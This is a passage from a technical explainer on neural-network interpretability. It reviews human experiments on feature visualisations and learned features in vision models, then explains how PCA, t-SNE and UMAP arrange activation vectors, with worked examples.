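Participants did ten points worse with synthetic images in Experiment II than in Experiment I, although the display was the same. The channels were different and over half the participants in Experiment II were lay people, but lay people's and experts' performance didn't differ significantly. The ranking of natural and synthetic images is therefore more certain than the size of the gap between them. Hand-picking the channels also made little difference, so participants probably didn't do worse with synthetic images because the random channels were unusually obscure.

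For some channels, one kind of image worked far better than the other, which the averages don't show. On the channel that was hardest with synthetic references, only four of the ten participants answered correctly, but nine did with photographs. For another channel it was the other way round. Borowski and colleagues found that the references for hard channels often varied widely or shared a feature that was not a familiar concept.

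### Photographs tested on photographs

One objection is that the test favours photographs. The test images and the natural reference images are both photographs with extreme activations, so a participant may match scenes and colours without knowing what excites the channel. Borowski and colleagues reply that natural inputs are the right test because researchers mainly want to explain how a network behaves on them. They add that supporters of feature visualisation see its not relying on real photographs as an advantage, because it is supposed to show more precisely what a unit responds to. If it did, the synthetic images should have helped more in this task.

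The reply shows which display is more useful for predicting responses to photographs, but not whether participants who used photographs had found the right feature. Suppose a channel detects birds, 95 per cent of the photographs that excite it most also contain a branch, and none of the weak ones do. A participant who thinks the channel detects branches will get 95 per cent of the trials right and guess on the rest, for a score of about 97.5 per cent.

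The synthetic reference images also produced activations about ten times as high as the photographs did. The researchers tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimisation early, but the resulting images had little contrast and hardly any recognisable features.

All the test images also came from the far ends of the activation range. The strongly activating image ranked between 91st and 110th out of 50,000 photographs, and the weakly activating one was among the lowest 20. Borowski and colleagues chose such images to measure the best performance people could reach. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) used less extreme test images for two versions of ResNet-50, another convolutional network. They kept the most extreme images as references but took the test images from the 99th, 95th or 85th percentile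 of activation.

Even the first of these steps sharply reduced accuracy with photographs and brought accuracy with synthetic images close to chance. An image at the 99th percentile is still a strong example, since only about 12,800 of the roughly 1.28 million training photographs excite the unit more. Units that were easy with extreme test images were not always easy with less extreme ones. Geirhos and colleagues proved that a unit's extremes don't determine its response to other images, and this experiment suggests that this also matters for people looking at ordinary photographs.

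The harder test would be unfair if strong and moderate activations came from different things, such as dogs and cars. Zimmermann and colleagues consider this unlikely because the distribution of activations has a single peak and tapers off smoothly. This is only weak evidence, since two different things can produce a distribution with one peak. The experiment also took references only from the top and bottom of the activation range. People might do better with references from the whole range, like those on feature pages for language models.

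### Predicting what happens when part of an image disappears

In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested the claim that synthetic images isolate what causes a unit to fire. If the claim is true, these images should help people predict how changing a photograph will affect the unit.

The researchers took a photograph that strongly excites an InceptionV1 channel and made two copies. In each copy, a plain 90 × 90 pixel square hid about a sixth of the picture. One square was placed to make the channel's activation as low as possible, and the other to keep it as high as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that excites the channel more. For a channel that detects dogs' heads, that would be the copy in which the head is still visible.

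Five groups of 50 online participants each saw a different kind of reference:

- nine synthetic images
- nine photographs
- five photographs and four synthetic images
- nine photographs, blurred except for the patch that matters most to the channel
- no references

Participants scored 60 per cent without references, 67 per cent with synthetic images (68 in the abstract), and between 66 and 67 per cent with the other three kinds of reference. Only the difference between having references and having none was statistically significant. Two of the researchers also took the test and scored 1 to 6 points higher than the online participants.

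Simple rules that ignore the channel did nearly as well. Always picking the copy in which the main object is less hidden would score about 63 per cent, as would always picking the copy whose square covers the plainer area. This explains how people can beat chance without references.

The result is evidence against a special causal advantage for synthetic images, but it doesn't rule out a small one, since the margin of error is about 4 points. The task may also leave little room for any display to do well, since even the blurred photographs, which point directly to the important patch, helped no more than the others. A fixed square is a crude way to remove a feature, and the two squares sometimes had similar effects. Accuracy tended to be higher when their effects differed more.

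The large lead that photographs had in the first task disappeared in this one. The two test images here are copies of the same photograph, so a general resemblance to the references doesn't favour either. Part of the photographs' earlier lead may have come from such resemblance.

### Larger and newer networks

To test whether newer networks are easier or harder to explain than InceptionV1, Zimmermann and colleagues in 2023 applied the original task, with nine strong and nine weak references, to nine image networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million parameters, and their training sets ranged from about 1 million to 400 million images. For each network, the researchers drew 84 units at random and collected answers from 30 people per unit. They gathered over 130,000 responses and kept the 76,000 that passed their quality checks.

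With photographs as references, people scored about 80 per cent for all the networks. None was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, were harder. The networks' accuracy on ImageNet varied much more, from about 60 to about 85 per cent. The researchers planned the study to detect differences of 10 points, the smallest they considered important in practice.

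Photographs helped people more than synthetic images in every network where the study compared them. The comparison excluded vision transformers because the researchers knew of no accepted way to synthesise images for them at the time. Synthetic images were much more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples than for the ordinary version, though still less helpful than photographs. With photographs, people who felt sure were more often right for almost every network, but with synthetic images this was true for two networks at most.

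Units in the same network differed far more in how easy they were to interpret than the networks' averages did. To find the easy ones, researchers would have to test every unit, which the study estimates would cost about $25,000 for the roughly 7,000 units of InceptionV1. The cost was one reason to look for a substitute for human participants. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) had proposed a numerical index of interpretability and discussed checking it against both the human task and a computer version of that task. In 2024, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel automated the task by measuring how similar the images look instead of asking people to judge them.

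Their measure correlates with the human results, according to a later account in Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. It also shows that the differences between networks come mainly from a minority of very hard units. The automated task makes it practical to test many more units. But if a measure of visual similarity can predict how well people do on the human task, people may be succeeding largely by matching similar images.

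### Neurons and learned features

All these experiments tested single neurons or channels, many of which may be polysemantic. In *Local vs distributed representations* (2024), Julien Colin and others compared neurons with learned directions. For each of 80 neurons from across the layers of ResNet-50, they took the 300 photographs that activate it most and applied non-negative matrix factorisation, the method that interfaces for single photographs use to group channels. Of the resulting directions, they chose the one that was most often the strongest in those photographs. If a neuron responds to both dogs and cars, such a direction might respond only to dogs.

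The researchers recruited 560 people for three experiments and analysed the answers of the 393 who passed the checks. Each person completed 40 trials on either neurons or learned directions, with nine strong and nine weak references per trial. People were significantly more accurate with the learned directions in all three experiments, including one that combined photographs with synthetic images. The advantage increased with layer depth.

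Some of this advantage follows from the method. Factorisation groups photographs that produce similar activations, so the top photographs for a direction are likely to look alike. Bolukbasi and colleagues also found that even random directions in BERT can have top examples with a clear pattern. It therefore matters that the photograph study also tested the effect on the network's output. Setting a learned direction to zero usually lowered the score for the image's class more than setting a neuron to zero did. This larger effect is not surprising, though, because a direction combines many neurons and the researchers had chosen directions that were strong in these photographs.

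The same study describes an earlier comparison for language models, from Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*. One of the researchers rated 162 features and neurons using text from the whole range of activations, and found the autoencoder's features much easier to interpret than the neurons. The wide sampling is a strength, but with only one rater, we can't tell how far other readers would agree.

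### What the weakest images contribute

Weakly activating images raise people's scores, but sometimes without helping them understand the unit. In one trial that Colin and colleagues reproduce, the weak references show that the unit does not detect corn, so a participant who sees corn in one test image can choose the other without knowing what the unit does detect. Several participants in the study by Borowski and colleagues described this strategy, so the second experiment varied the weak images.

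In a control experiment, Colin and colleagues measured how well people could do with this strategy. They kept the weak references but replaced the strong ones with photographs ranked about 25,000th out of 50,000, which contain little or no information about what excites the unit. Participants still scored 60.0 per cent for ResNet-50 and 53.6 per cent for a vision transformer, both significantly above chance. People in the 2020 study scored close to chance without any references, so the test images alone probably don't explain this result.

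The control also affects comparisons between networks. In the 2023 study, ResNet-50 scored 83 per cent and the vision transformer scored 80. When Colin and colleagues subtract the new baselines from these scores, the transformer is ahead, at about 27 points above its baseline compared with 23 for ResNet-50.

The reversal depends on this way of correcting the scores. Suppose instead that participants can solve a trial either by elimination or by recognising the feature, that the two are independent, and that they guess when both fail. For ResNet-50, elimination solves 20 per cent of the trials and the two together solve 66 per cent, so recognition must succeed in

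(0.66 − 0.20) / (1 − 0.20) = 57.5 per cent

of them. The same calculation gives 56.9 per cent for the transformer. On this assumption the networks are practically equal, so neither ranking is secure.

In the second experiment in *Local vs distributed representations*, the researchers tried to prevent elimination by choosing weak images that resembled the strong ones. If the strong references showed fish, for example, they looked for fish among the 400 weakest photographs. If too few had the same class label, they accepted progressively broader categories. Accuracy for neurons in the deepest block of layers fell sharply, as one would expect if people had been telling whole classes apart. But the difference between this experiment and the first was not statistically significant. Many of the matches were loose, so the researchers consider the control only a partial success.

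For some units, the weakest images also show differences that hardly matter to the network. Borowski and colleagues recorded activations before InceptionV1 replaces negative values with zero, and their weakest photographs had negative average activations. Strongly and slightly negative activations both become zero at that step. A viewer may correctly learn that corn drives a channel far below zero, but later layers receive the same zero for corn as for many other things that don't excite the channel.

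Photographs that resemble the strong examples but don't excite the unit would probably be more informative. If a unit seems to detect dogs, a low activation for a photograph of a wolf rules out more explanations than a low activation for one of a lighthouse. MMD-critic would not supply such examples, because its criticisms also excite the unit. Contrasting examples can also help explain decisions rather than units. In 2019, Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook studied them alongside typical examples in an interface for a program that recognises drawings.

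### Pointing and describing

Because of the problem with elimination, Colin and colleagues replaced the choice between two images with two other tasks. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers. For each feature, they showed people one synthetic image and nine strongly activating photographs with a heat map for each photograph, but no weakly activating images. In the first task, participants saw a new photograph and clicked where they thought the feature was active. In the second, they described the feature in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

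A click scores 50 if the feature's activation at that point equals the photograph's average, and 100 if it equals the photograph's maximum. A description's plausibility score is its similarity, as measured by CLIP, to the most active patches of the nine photographs. Its agreement score is its similarity to other people's descriptions of the same feature.

| Network | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
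|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, a smaller version | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

The differences between the plausibility scores are larger than they look, because the possible scores run only from about 0.13 to 0.35, and chance is 0.19. The last four networks are foundation models, which learned from large general collections of images, in some cases with captions, and serve many purposes. All four scored lower on pointing and on both measures of description than ViT-B, the network of the same size that learned from labelled images.

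People were most confident about DINOv2, although they pointed least accurately for it and agreed least about what its features meant. Confidence is therefore a poor way to choose between displays or networks. A researcher who feels sure of a pattern after looking through nine photographs may also be mistaken.

The best predictor of a network's score was how concentrated its features were. If a feature is active only on a small part of each photograph, viewers know where to look. Across the six networks, this measure had a rank correlation of 0.91 with pointing and 0.99 with plausibility. The 2023 study found no reliable relationship of this kind when it compared single units by how concentrated their activations were. Both results can hold, since one is about differences between networks and the other is about differences between units. However, the comparison covers only six networks, and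 other properties may vary along with concentration.

The choice of features may also have favoured the networks trained on labelled images. Colin and colleagues selected the features that mattered most for classifying ImageNet photographs, and networks trained to name objects are likely to have clear features for that task. They didn't test whether the same networks would do better on features important for other tasks, such as judging distance.

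In a pilot with 80 units, a random subset of 30 units gave a steadier estimate of a network's average score than all 80 units with three trials on a single image each. The researchers therefore tested between 545 and 1,305 features per network, usually with few answers for each. This design suits comparing networks, but judging whether a particular feature is easy to understand takes many answers about that feature.

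### Success at prediction and finding flaws

*Local vs distributed representations* treats the choice between two images as a test of how visually coherent a unit's top examples are, and calls this a loose proxy for interpretability. People can sort images correctly without being able to say what the groups have in common. Borowski and colleagues were often surprised that participants had found the right answer, and could not see how.

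Asking for a description removes some of this doubt, but CLIP compares the description with the photographs, not with the unit. For the bird detector, "branches" would get a good plausibility score, and several people might agree on it. Clicking is a stricter test, because a person who thinks the unit detects branches would click on the branch, while the activation is on the bird. But the heat map used to score the clicks is only an estimate of where the feature is active. When Colin and colleagues scored the same clicks against a second kind of heat map, the scores fell by 6 to 14 points and the order of the networks changed somewhat, although ViT-B stayed first.

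Prediction tasks are also easier than research because the experimenter has already chosen the unit, the references and the question. Someone looking for an unexpected flaw in a network doesn't know which unit to examine or what kind of input reveals the problem, and may need to notice something nobody asked about. In the occlusion experiment, participants typically spent between 4 and 9 seconds on a trial, which leaves little time to form and reject several explanations.

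Rare flaws are especially hard to see with this kind of display. Suppose a unit detects dogs, but one in 200 of the photographs that strongly activate it contains a certain watermark and no dog. Nine photographs chosen at random from this group will all show dogs 96 per cent of the time (0.995⁹ ≈ 0.956). Test images rarely contain the watermark, so a participant who has never seen it will still score close to 100 per cent. A viewer would need about 139 photographs to have an even chance of seeing the watermark at least once, and would then have to notice it.

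A more direct experiment would plant a known flaw in a network, show each group of people a different display and count how many in each group find the flaw. Some displays could show well over nine examples, and some could arrange the photographs by similarity instead of in a list, so that a few watermarked images would appear together. None of the experiments above did this, so their scores apply best to a person who has already chosen a unit and wants to know what usually activates it.

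## How t-SNE and UMAP arrange many examples

A program can arrange photographs on a screen by comparing their activation vectors, because a layer of the network represents two photographs as similar if their vectors are close together. But a vector from mixed4c has 512 coordinates, and a screen has only two. At most three points in a plane can all be equally far from one another, while in ten dimensions 11 can, as van der Maaten and Hinton point out in *Visualizing Data using t-SNE* (2008). Every flat plot therefore gets some distances wrong, and the algorithms differ in which distances they are designed to preserve.

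### Principal component analysis

The simplest method is principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the two directions in which the vectors vary most. If *x̄* is the average vector, PCA first finds the direction *u*₁, of length 1, for which the numbers *u*₁ · (*x* − *x̄*) have the largest variance. It then finds the direction *u*₂ with the largest variance among those perpendicular to *u*₁. The coordinates of a vector *x* in the plot are

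*u*₁ · (*x* − *x̄*) and *u*₂ · (*x* − *x̄*).

PCA is like turning an object until it casts its widest shadow. Projection can't lengthen distances, so two points that are far apart in a PCA plot are at least as far apart in the layer's 512-dimensional space. Points that are close together in the plot may still be far apart in one of the other 510 directions. Activations vary more in some directions than in others, so in practice the plot keeps more than the 0.4 per cent of the variance it would keep if all 512 directions varied equally.

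The directions with the most variance don't always separate groups. *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization* (Arora, Hu and Kothari, 2018) shows ten artificial clusters whose centres are half a cluster radius apart. PCA merges them into a single cloud, while t-SNE displays them separately. Van der Maaten and Hinton explain that linear methods such as PCA focus on keeping unlike vectors far apart. If the vectors lie on a curved surface, it is usually more important to keep similar ones close together, which a linear method often can't do. PCA is still useful as a first step. Van der Maaten and Hinton used it in all their experiments to reduce the data to 30 dimensions before running t-SNE, which saves time and removes some noise without distorting the distances much.

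### How t-SNE turns distances into affinities

t-SNE, short for t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding, sacrifices large distances to get small ones right. It first replaces the distances from each vector *x*ᵢ with affinities that add up to 1:

*p*(*j*|*i*) = exp(−|*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ|² / 2*σ*ᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−|*x*ᵢ − *x*ₖ|² / 2*σ*ᵢ²)

The sum runs over every vector except *x*ᵢ. The affinity decreases with distance, following a Gaussian curve of width *σ*ᵢ.

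If three points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3, a Gaussian of width 1 centered on the first point has a value of exp(−1/2) ≈ 0.607 at the second and exp(−9/2) ≈ 0.011 at the third. Dividing each value by their sum gives affinities of about 0.982 and 0.018. The third point is three times as far away as the second, but its affinity is less than a fiftieth as large.

The user doesn't choose the widths directly but sets the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours that count for each point. Its definition is

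perplexity = 2^*H*, where *H* = −Σⱼ *p*(*j*|*i*) log₂ *p*(*j*|*i*).

For the first point, *H* is 0.13 and the perplexity is about 1.09, so the point has little more than one effective neighbour. If both affinities were 0.5, the perplexity would be 2. With the same width, the second and third points have perplexities of 1.61 and 1.31.

For each point, the program tries a width, calculates the perplexity, and then widens or narrows the curve until the perplexity matches the value set for all points. For a perplexity of 1.5, the three widths are about 1.49, 0.91 and 1.17. Each point then has an affinity of 0.86 to its nearer neighbour and 0.14 to its farther one, whatever the actual distances. In real data, the curves become narrow where vectors are dense and wide where they are sparse. Van der Maaten and Hinton give 5 to 50 as typical perplexities, and Böhm, Berens and Kobak give 30 as the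 usual default.

So far, the affinity of *i* to *j* can differ from that of *j* to *i*. The program averages the two and divides by the number of vectors, *n*, so that all the affinities together add up to 1:

*p*ᵢⱼ = (*p*(*j*|*i*) + *p*(*i*|*j*)) / 2*n*

With all widths at 1, this gives 0.300 for the points at 0 and 1, 0.184 for those at 1 and 3, and 0.016 for those at 0 and 3. The averaging also gives every outlier some influence on the result, because each vector's own affinities add up to 1 before they are averaged. A single formula for both directions would give a remote vector almost no affinity to any other, so its place in the plot would hardly affect the result.

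### Fitting the affinities in a plane

t-SNE next needs affinities between the positions *y* in the plot. Its predecessor, SNE, used a bell curve here too, which led to what van der Maaten and Hinton call the crowding problem. Suppose that the vectors around *x*ᵢ fill a ten-dimensional region evenly. The shell between distances 1 and 2 then has 1,023 times as much room as the ball inside it (2¹⁰ − 1). In a plane, the corresponding ring has only three times as much room as the disc inside it. If the plot shows the nearest vectors correctly, the moderately distant ones don't fit around them and end up much too far away. In SNE, each of these distant points pulls only slightly, but there are so many that together they squeeze the plot towards its centre and close the gaps between clusters.

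t-SNE uses a curve with a heavier tail, the Student t-distribution with one degree of freedom:

*q*ᵢⱼ = (1 + |*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ|²)⁻¹ / *Z*

*Z* is the sum of the numerators over all pairs. At half the maximum similarity, the distance is 0.83 on SNE's curve and 1 on t-SNE's. At a hundredth of the maximum, the distances are about 2.1 and 10. Near neighbours therefore stay close, while moderately different vectors have much more room.

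The program then looks for positions that make the two sets of affinities agree. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

*C* = Σ *p*ᵢⱼ log (*p*ᵢⱼ / *q*ᵢⱼ),

where the sum runs over all pairs. The loss is large if two neighbouring vectors end up far apart in the plot. It is small if two unlike vectors end up close together, because this mistake only uses up some of the plot's total affinity. This is why t-SNE preserves neighbourhoods better than large distances.

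To reduce the loss, gradient descent repeatedly moves each point in the direction

Σⱼ (*p*ᵢⱼ − *q*ᵢⱼ) (*y*ⱼ − *y*ᵢ) / (1 + |*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ|²).

Two points attract each other if their affinity in the data is higher than in the plot, and repel each other if it is lower. Even a perfect copy of the three points, with a width of 1 for each, would not stay as it is:

| Points | Affinity in the data | Affinity in the plot | Effect |
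|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 0.300 | 0.313 | Slight repulsion |
| 1 and 3 | 0.184 | 0.125 | Attraction |
| 0 and 3 | 0.016 | 0.063 | Repulsion |

The loss for this copy is about 0.08. In the next step, the first point moves away from the other two, which move towards each other. The plot therefore exaggerates a gap that was smaller than the neighbouring gap in the data, because t-SNE moves points to match affinities rather than distances.

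The original program starts from random positions close together and takes 1,000 steps. For the first 50, it multiplies all the *p*ᵢⱼ by 4, a trick called early exaggeration. The *q*ᵢⱼ must still add up to 1, so almost all of them are too small to match, and the program works mainly on the pairs with the highest affinities. Similar points gather into tight clusters, and the empty space between them lets whole clusters move to better positions. Newer programs usually multiply by 12 for 250 steps. Different starting positions can still lead to different arrangements, although van der Maaten and Hinton found that the quality of the arrangements didn't vary much.

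The 2008 version of t-SNE compares every pair of vectors, which becomes impractical above about 10,000 vectors. Newer versions calculate affinities only between each vector and its nearest neighbors, and the number of neighbors is usually three times the perplexity. For 300,000 vectors and a perplexity of 30, that means 27 million affinities instead of 45 billion pairs. Newer versions also approximate the repulsion between distant points.

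Van der Maaten and Hinton suggested another way to handle large datasets, using many more examples than the plot displays. They plotted 6,000 handwritten digits but calculated the affinities from all 60,000 in the collection. The program linked each digit to its 20 nearest neighbours and took random walks along the links. The affinity of one displayed digit to another was the share of walks from the first that reached the second before any other displayed digit. Two displayed digits count as closer if many undisplayed ones lie between them. A classifier that gives each digit the label of its nearest neighbour had an error rate of 5.13 per cent using the plot's two coordinates, compared with 5.75 per cent using the original 784 pixel values, although the information from the undisplayed digits may have helped.

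### How UMAP differs

McInnes, Healy and Melville (2018) derive UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) from topology, but the calculation just builds a graph of neighbours and then draws it in a plane.

For each vector, the program finds the *k* nearest neighbours, by default 15. If *ρ*ᵢ is the distance to the nearest one, the link to a neighbour at distance *d* has the weight

exp(−(*d* − *ρ*ᵢ) / *σ*ᵢ).

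The program chooses *σ*ᵢ so that the weights add up to log₂ *k*, or about 3.9 for 15 neighbours. This serves a similar purpose to the perplexity search in t-SNE. The nearest neighbour always has a weight of 1, however far away it is, so no vector is cut off from all the others. If a link has weight *a* from one end and *b* from the other, the combined weight is *a* + *b* − *ab*. For example, weights of 0.5 and 0.4 combine to 0.7.

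UMAP uses a curve much like t-SNE's for distances in the plane. The min-dist setting adjusts the curve's shape and determines how tightly the points can pack. McInnes and colleagues regard this setting as mainly aesthetic. The number of neighbours has more effect on what the plot shows, since a small number brings out fine detail and a large one the broad arrangement.

If *v* is the weight of a link in the data and *w* the similarity of its two ends in the plot, the loss for that pair is

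*v* log (*v* / *w*) + (1 − *v*) log ((1 − *v*) / (1 − *w*)).

The first part pulls linked points together, and the second pushes unlinked points apart. t-SNE's repulsion comes from *Z* instead. *Z* makes the affinities in the plot add up to 1, so bringing unlike points together leaves less affinity for other pairs. UMAP doesn't require its affinities to add up to a fixed total, so it can work on one pair at a time. It also uses negative sampling to avoid calculating the repulsion between all pairs. Each time it pulls a point along a link, it pushes that point away from a few others chosen at random, five by default.

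UMAP usually starts from a spectral layout, a rough arrangement computed from the links of the neighbour graph, while the original t-SNE starts from random positions. McInnes and colleagues say that UMAP is faster and "arguably preserves more of the global structure". The starting positions may explain some of the difference in global structure, because later research found that they strongly affect the large-scale arrangement in both methods.

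### A balance of attraction and repulsion

Although t-SNE and UMAP come from different theories, they do nearly the same thing. Böhm, Berens and Kobak (2020), in *Attraction-Repulsion Spectrum in Neighbor Embeddings*, write the movement of a point in t-SNE as the difference of two sums. With *v*ᵢⱼ = *n* *p*ᵢⱼ and *w*ᵢⱼ = 1/(1 + |*y*ᵢ − *y*ⱼ|²), it is proportional to

Σⱼ *v*ᵢⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ (*y*ⱼ − *y*ᵢ) − (*n*/*Z*) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ² (*y*ⱼ − *y*ᵢ).

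The first sum attracts neighbours, and the second repels all pairs. UMAP has the same attraction and almost the same repulsion, but a different factor in front of the repulsion.

To find out which differences matter, Böhm and colleagues removed them one at a time. They started both algorithms from a PCA plot. They also replaced the carefully calculated affinities with a simple yes or no, depending on whether one vector was among the other's 15 nearest neighbours. These changes made little difference to the plots. Changing the balance of forces had a large effect. When they kept multiplying the attraction by some factor after the early stage of t-SNE, the plot of 70,000 handwritten digits changed as follows:

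| Attraction multiplied by | Result for the digits |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary t-SNE) | Ten clusters with little space between them |
| 4 (similar to UMAP) | Smaller clusters, wide gaps, and two groups of similar digits: 4, 7, 9 and 3, 5, 8 |
| 30 | All the clusters connected |

Strong repulsion shows separate clusters better and keeps more of each point's nearest neighbours, while strong attraction shows gradual transitions better. Both plots of the digits are valid. The one with strong repulsion better shows whether a layer distinguishes a 4 from a 9, and the one with strong attraction better shows which digits the layer treats as similar.

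Böhm and colleagues trace UMAP's weaker repulsion to negative sampling, which earlier accounts had treated as a way to save time. When UMAP samples *m* random points per pull in a dataset of *n* examples, it applies only about *m*/*n* of the repulsion in its published formula. For 70,000 digits and five random points, that is 1/14,000. The factor of 4 in the table instead compares UMAP with t-SNE, which also weakens its repulsion, by a factor of *n*/*Z* that is typically between 1/50 and 1/100. The forces change again as the points move closer together.

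*From t-SNE to UMAP with contrastive learning* (Damrich, Böhm and colleagues, 2022) gives another explanation for the tighter clusters. In t-SNE, *Z* is the total of the similarities in the plot, so it depends on where the points are. Negative sampling has the same effect as fixing *Z* in advance at the number of pairs divided by *m*. For the 70,000 digits, this is about 490 million, roughly a hundred times the value t-SNE reaches. The similarities can only approach such a large total if linked points move very close together.

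Damrich and colleagues tested this with a version of the algorithm that lets the user set the constant. With t-SNE's value, the plot closely resembled t-SNE's, and with UMAP's value, it resembled UMAP's. The wide gaps in a UMAP plot are therefore partly a product of how the program samples, and they are not evidence that UMAP has found more distinct groups than t-SNE. The researchers recommend looking at several plots with different constants to avoid reading too much into any one.

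### Guarantees for well-separated clusters

None of this shows that groups in the data will appear as groups in the plot. For t-SNE, two theorems prove that they will under certain conditions, and both analyse the algorithm with exaggerated affinities.

In *Clustering with t-SNE, provably* (Linderman and Steinerberger, 2017), the first theorem assumes that the affinities within each cluster are high enough and that the exaggeration *α* and the step size *h* suit the data. It then shows that each cluster in the plot shrinks exponentially until its diameter is at most

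*c* · *h* · (*α* · *S* + 1/*n*),

where *c* is a constant and *S* is the total affinity of a point to points in other clusters. If the clusters hardly resemble one another, *S* is close to zero and each of them contracts to a very small spot. The standard settings meet the conditions up to roughly 20,000 points. For larger datasets the clusters still shrink, but more slowly, and Linderman and Steinerberger suggest increasing the exaggeration to about *n*/10 with a step size of about 1.

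This theorem doesn't rule out two clusters shrinking onto the same spot. Linderman and Steinerberger consider that extremely unlikely with random starting positions, but Arora and colleagues wanted a proof that the clusters stay apart. They call a cluster fully visible if the distance between any two of its points is at most half the distance from either one to any point outside the cluster. This definition only approximates what people see. Two long parallel lines, for example, look like two clusters but don't satisfy it.

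Their theorem makes three assumptions about the data, in which *b* is a typical squared distance within a cluster and *γ* is a tolerance:

- No cluster has less than a tenth of the average number of points.
- Squared distances within a cluster are never less than *b*/(1 + *γ*), and each point has at least 51 per cent of its cluster within a squared distance of *b*.
- Squared distances between points in different clusters are at least 1 + *γ* log *n* times the larger of the two clusters' values of *b*.

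For example, with 10,000 points and a tolerance of 0.1, the last condition requires distances between clusters to be about 1.4 times those within them. Under these assumptions, t-SNE with early exaggeration makes every cluster fully visible with high probability. It can also show a cluster that has no separate centre. If two round clouds have the same centre and one is between 1.5 and 10 times as wide as the other, the narrower cloud provably becomes almost fully visible.

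Activation vectors may not meet this theorem's conditions, because the vectors for photographs of one class can form a long band or several smaller groups in a layer. Linderman and Steinerberger's result allows more varied shapes but guarantees less. Neither theorem covers UMAP. Both assume the data have clusters, so neither shows that every cluster in a plot is real, and t-SNE can display clusters in data that have none.

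### Plots of what a network has learned

In 2014, Andrej Karpathy made a map of 50,000 ImageNet photographs to see which ones a convolutional network represents similarly. He took 4,096 activations from a late layer for each photograph and arranged the vectors with t-SNE. His map shows the photographs themselves instead of the dots used in most embedding plots, so a viewer can look at a neighbourhood and judge what its members share.

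Embedding browsers serve the same purpose for language models. Each point is a word, sentence or document, positioned using a vector that the model produces. In Google's Embedding Projector, users can switch between PCA, t-SNE and UMAP, and select a point to list its nearest neighbours in the original space. This list is a useful check because the nearest points on the screen may be different. Apple's Embedding Atlas, released in 2025, adds search and automatic cluster labels. These browsers help users find groups of texts they didn't know to look for, but users still have to read the texts to learn why the model put them together.

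In *Visualizing the Hidden Activity of Artificial Neural Networks* (2016), Rauber, Fadel and colleagues used t-SNE to study how training changes a network. They trained convolutional networks and plain networks with four hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each. The small training images came from MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers in photographs) and CIFAR-10 (photographs of ten kinds of object). Each plot showed the activations for 2,000 images as points coloured by class. The researchers also calculated the neighbourhood hit, the average share of a point's six nearest neighbours in the plot that belong to its own class.

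| Test images | What the plot shows | Neighbourhood hit |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Pixels | 89% |
| MNIST | Plain network, last hidden layer, before training | 84% |
| MNIST | Plain network, last hidden layer, after training | 98% |
| SVHN | Plain network, last hidden layer, before training | 21% |
| SVHN | Plain network, first hidden layer, after training | 53% |
| SVHN | Plain network, last hidden layer, after training | 67% |
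| SVHN | Convolutional network, last hidden layer, after training | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional network, last hidden layer, after training | 53% |

The untrained network scored surprisingly well on MNIST. Its random weights preserve much of the structure already in the pixels, so a plot with clear classes doesn't by itself show that a network has learned them. Comparing the network before and after training shows what it learned, especially for SVHN. The two SVHN rows for the trained network show that its later layers separate the classes better than its first layer.

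The CIFAR-10 result shows that a plot can also understate what a layer distinguishes. Only 53 per cent of neighbours share a class, but the network classifies 79 per cent of these images correctly by applying one simple calculation to the same activations. Rauber and colleagues therefore take clear separation in a plot to imply that the classes are easy to tell apart, but don't take poor separation to imply that they are hard to tell apart.

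Their most useful discovery was unplanned. In the SVHN plots, every digit formed two clusters. When they looked at the images, they found that one cluster held dark digits on light backgrounds and the other held light digits on dark backgrounds. They suspected that this difference made the task needlessly hard, so they converted the images to outlines and trained the networks again. The plain network's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, or 1,030 test images, and the convolutional network's rose by 0.65 points. The two clusters per digit also disappeared. The improvement is better evidence than the plot alone because it confirms a prediction the researchers drew from the plot.

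Rauber and colleagues wanted to follow the same images from layer to layer, but separate runs of t-SNE can put the same cluster in different places, which would look like a change in the network. They therefore started each layer's run from the finished plot of the first layer, and drew a line through each image's successive positions. For MNIST, the classes were already well separated in the first hidden layer. The later layers mostly tightened the clusters, and few images moved from one cluster to another.

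They also made plots in which each point is a neuron, to see whether neurons specialise in particular classes. The distance between two neurons was 1 − |*r*|, where *r* is the correlation between their activations over the images, so two neurons that always respond in opposite ways count as similar. For these plots, they used multidimensional scaling, which tries to preserve all the distances, because it grouped related neurons more coherently than t-SNE did. The neurons that best distinguished the digit 8 from other digits were scattered over the plot before training and close together after it.

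The two kinds of plot can also be used together. In the convolutional network trained on SVHN, neuron 460 seemed from the neuron plot to be associated with the digit 3. When the researchers coloured the plot of images by this neuron's activation, only one of the two clusters of 3s had high activations, the one with light backgrounds. The neuron also responded strongly to one image from another cluster, a 5 on a light background that looked rather like a 3.

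## What t-SNE and UMAP plots distort

The images confirmed that the two clusters Rauber and colleagues saw for each digit were real. Other noticeable features of such plots come from the algorithm. Cluster sizes, the gaps between clusters and sometimes the clusters themselves can look the same for very different activation vectors, or different for nearly identical ones. Most of these distortions result from a particular step in t-SNE or UMAP.

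### Cluster sizes

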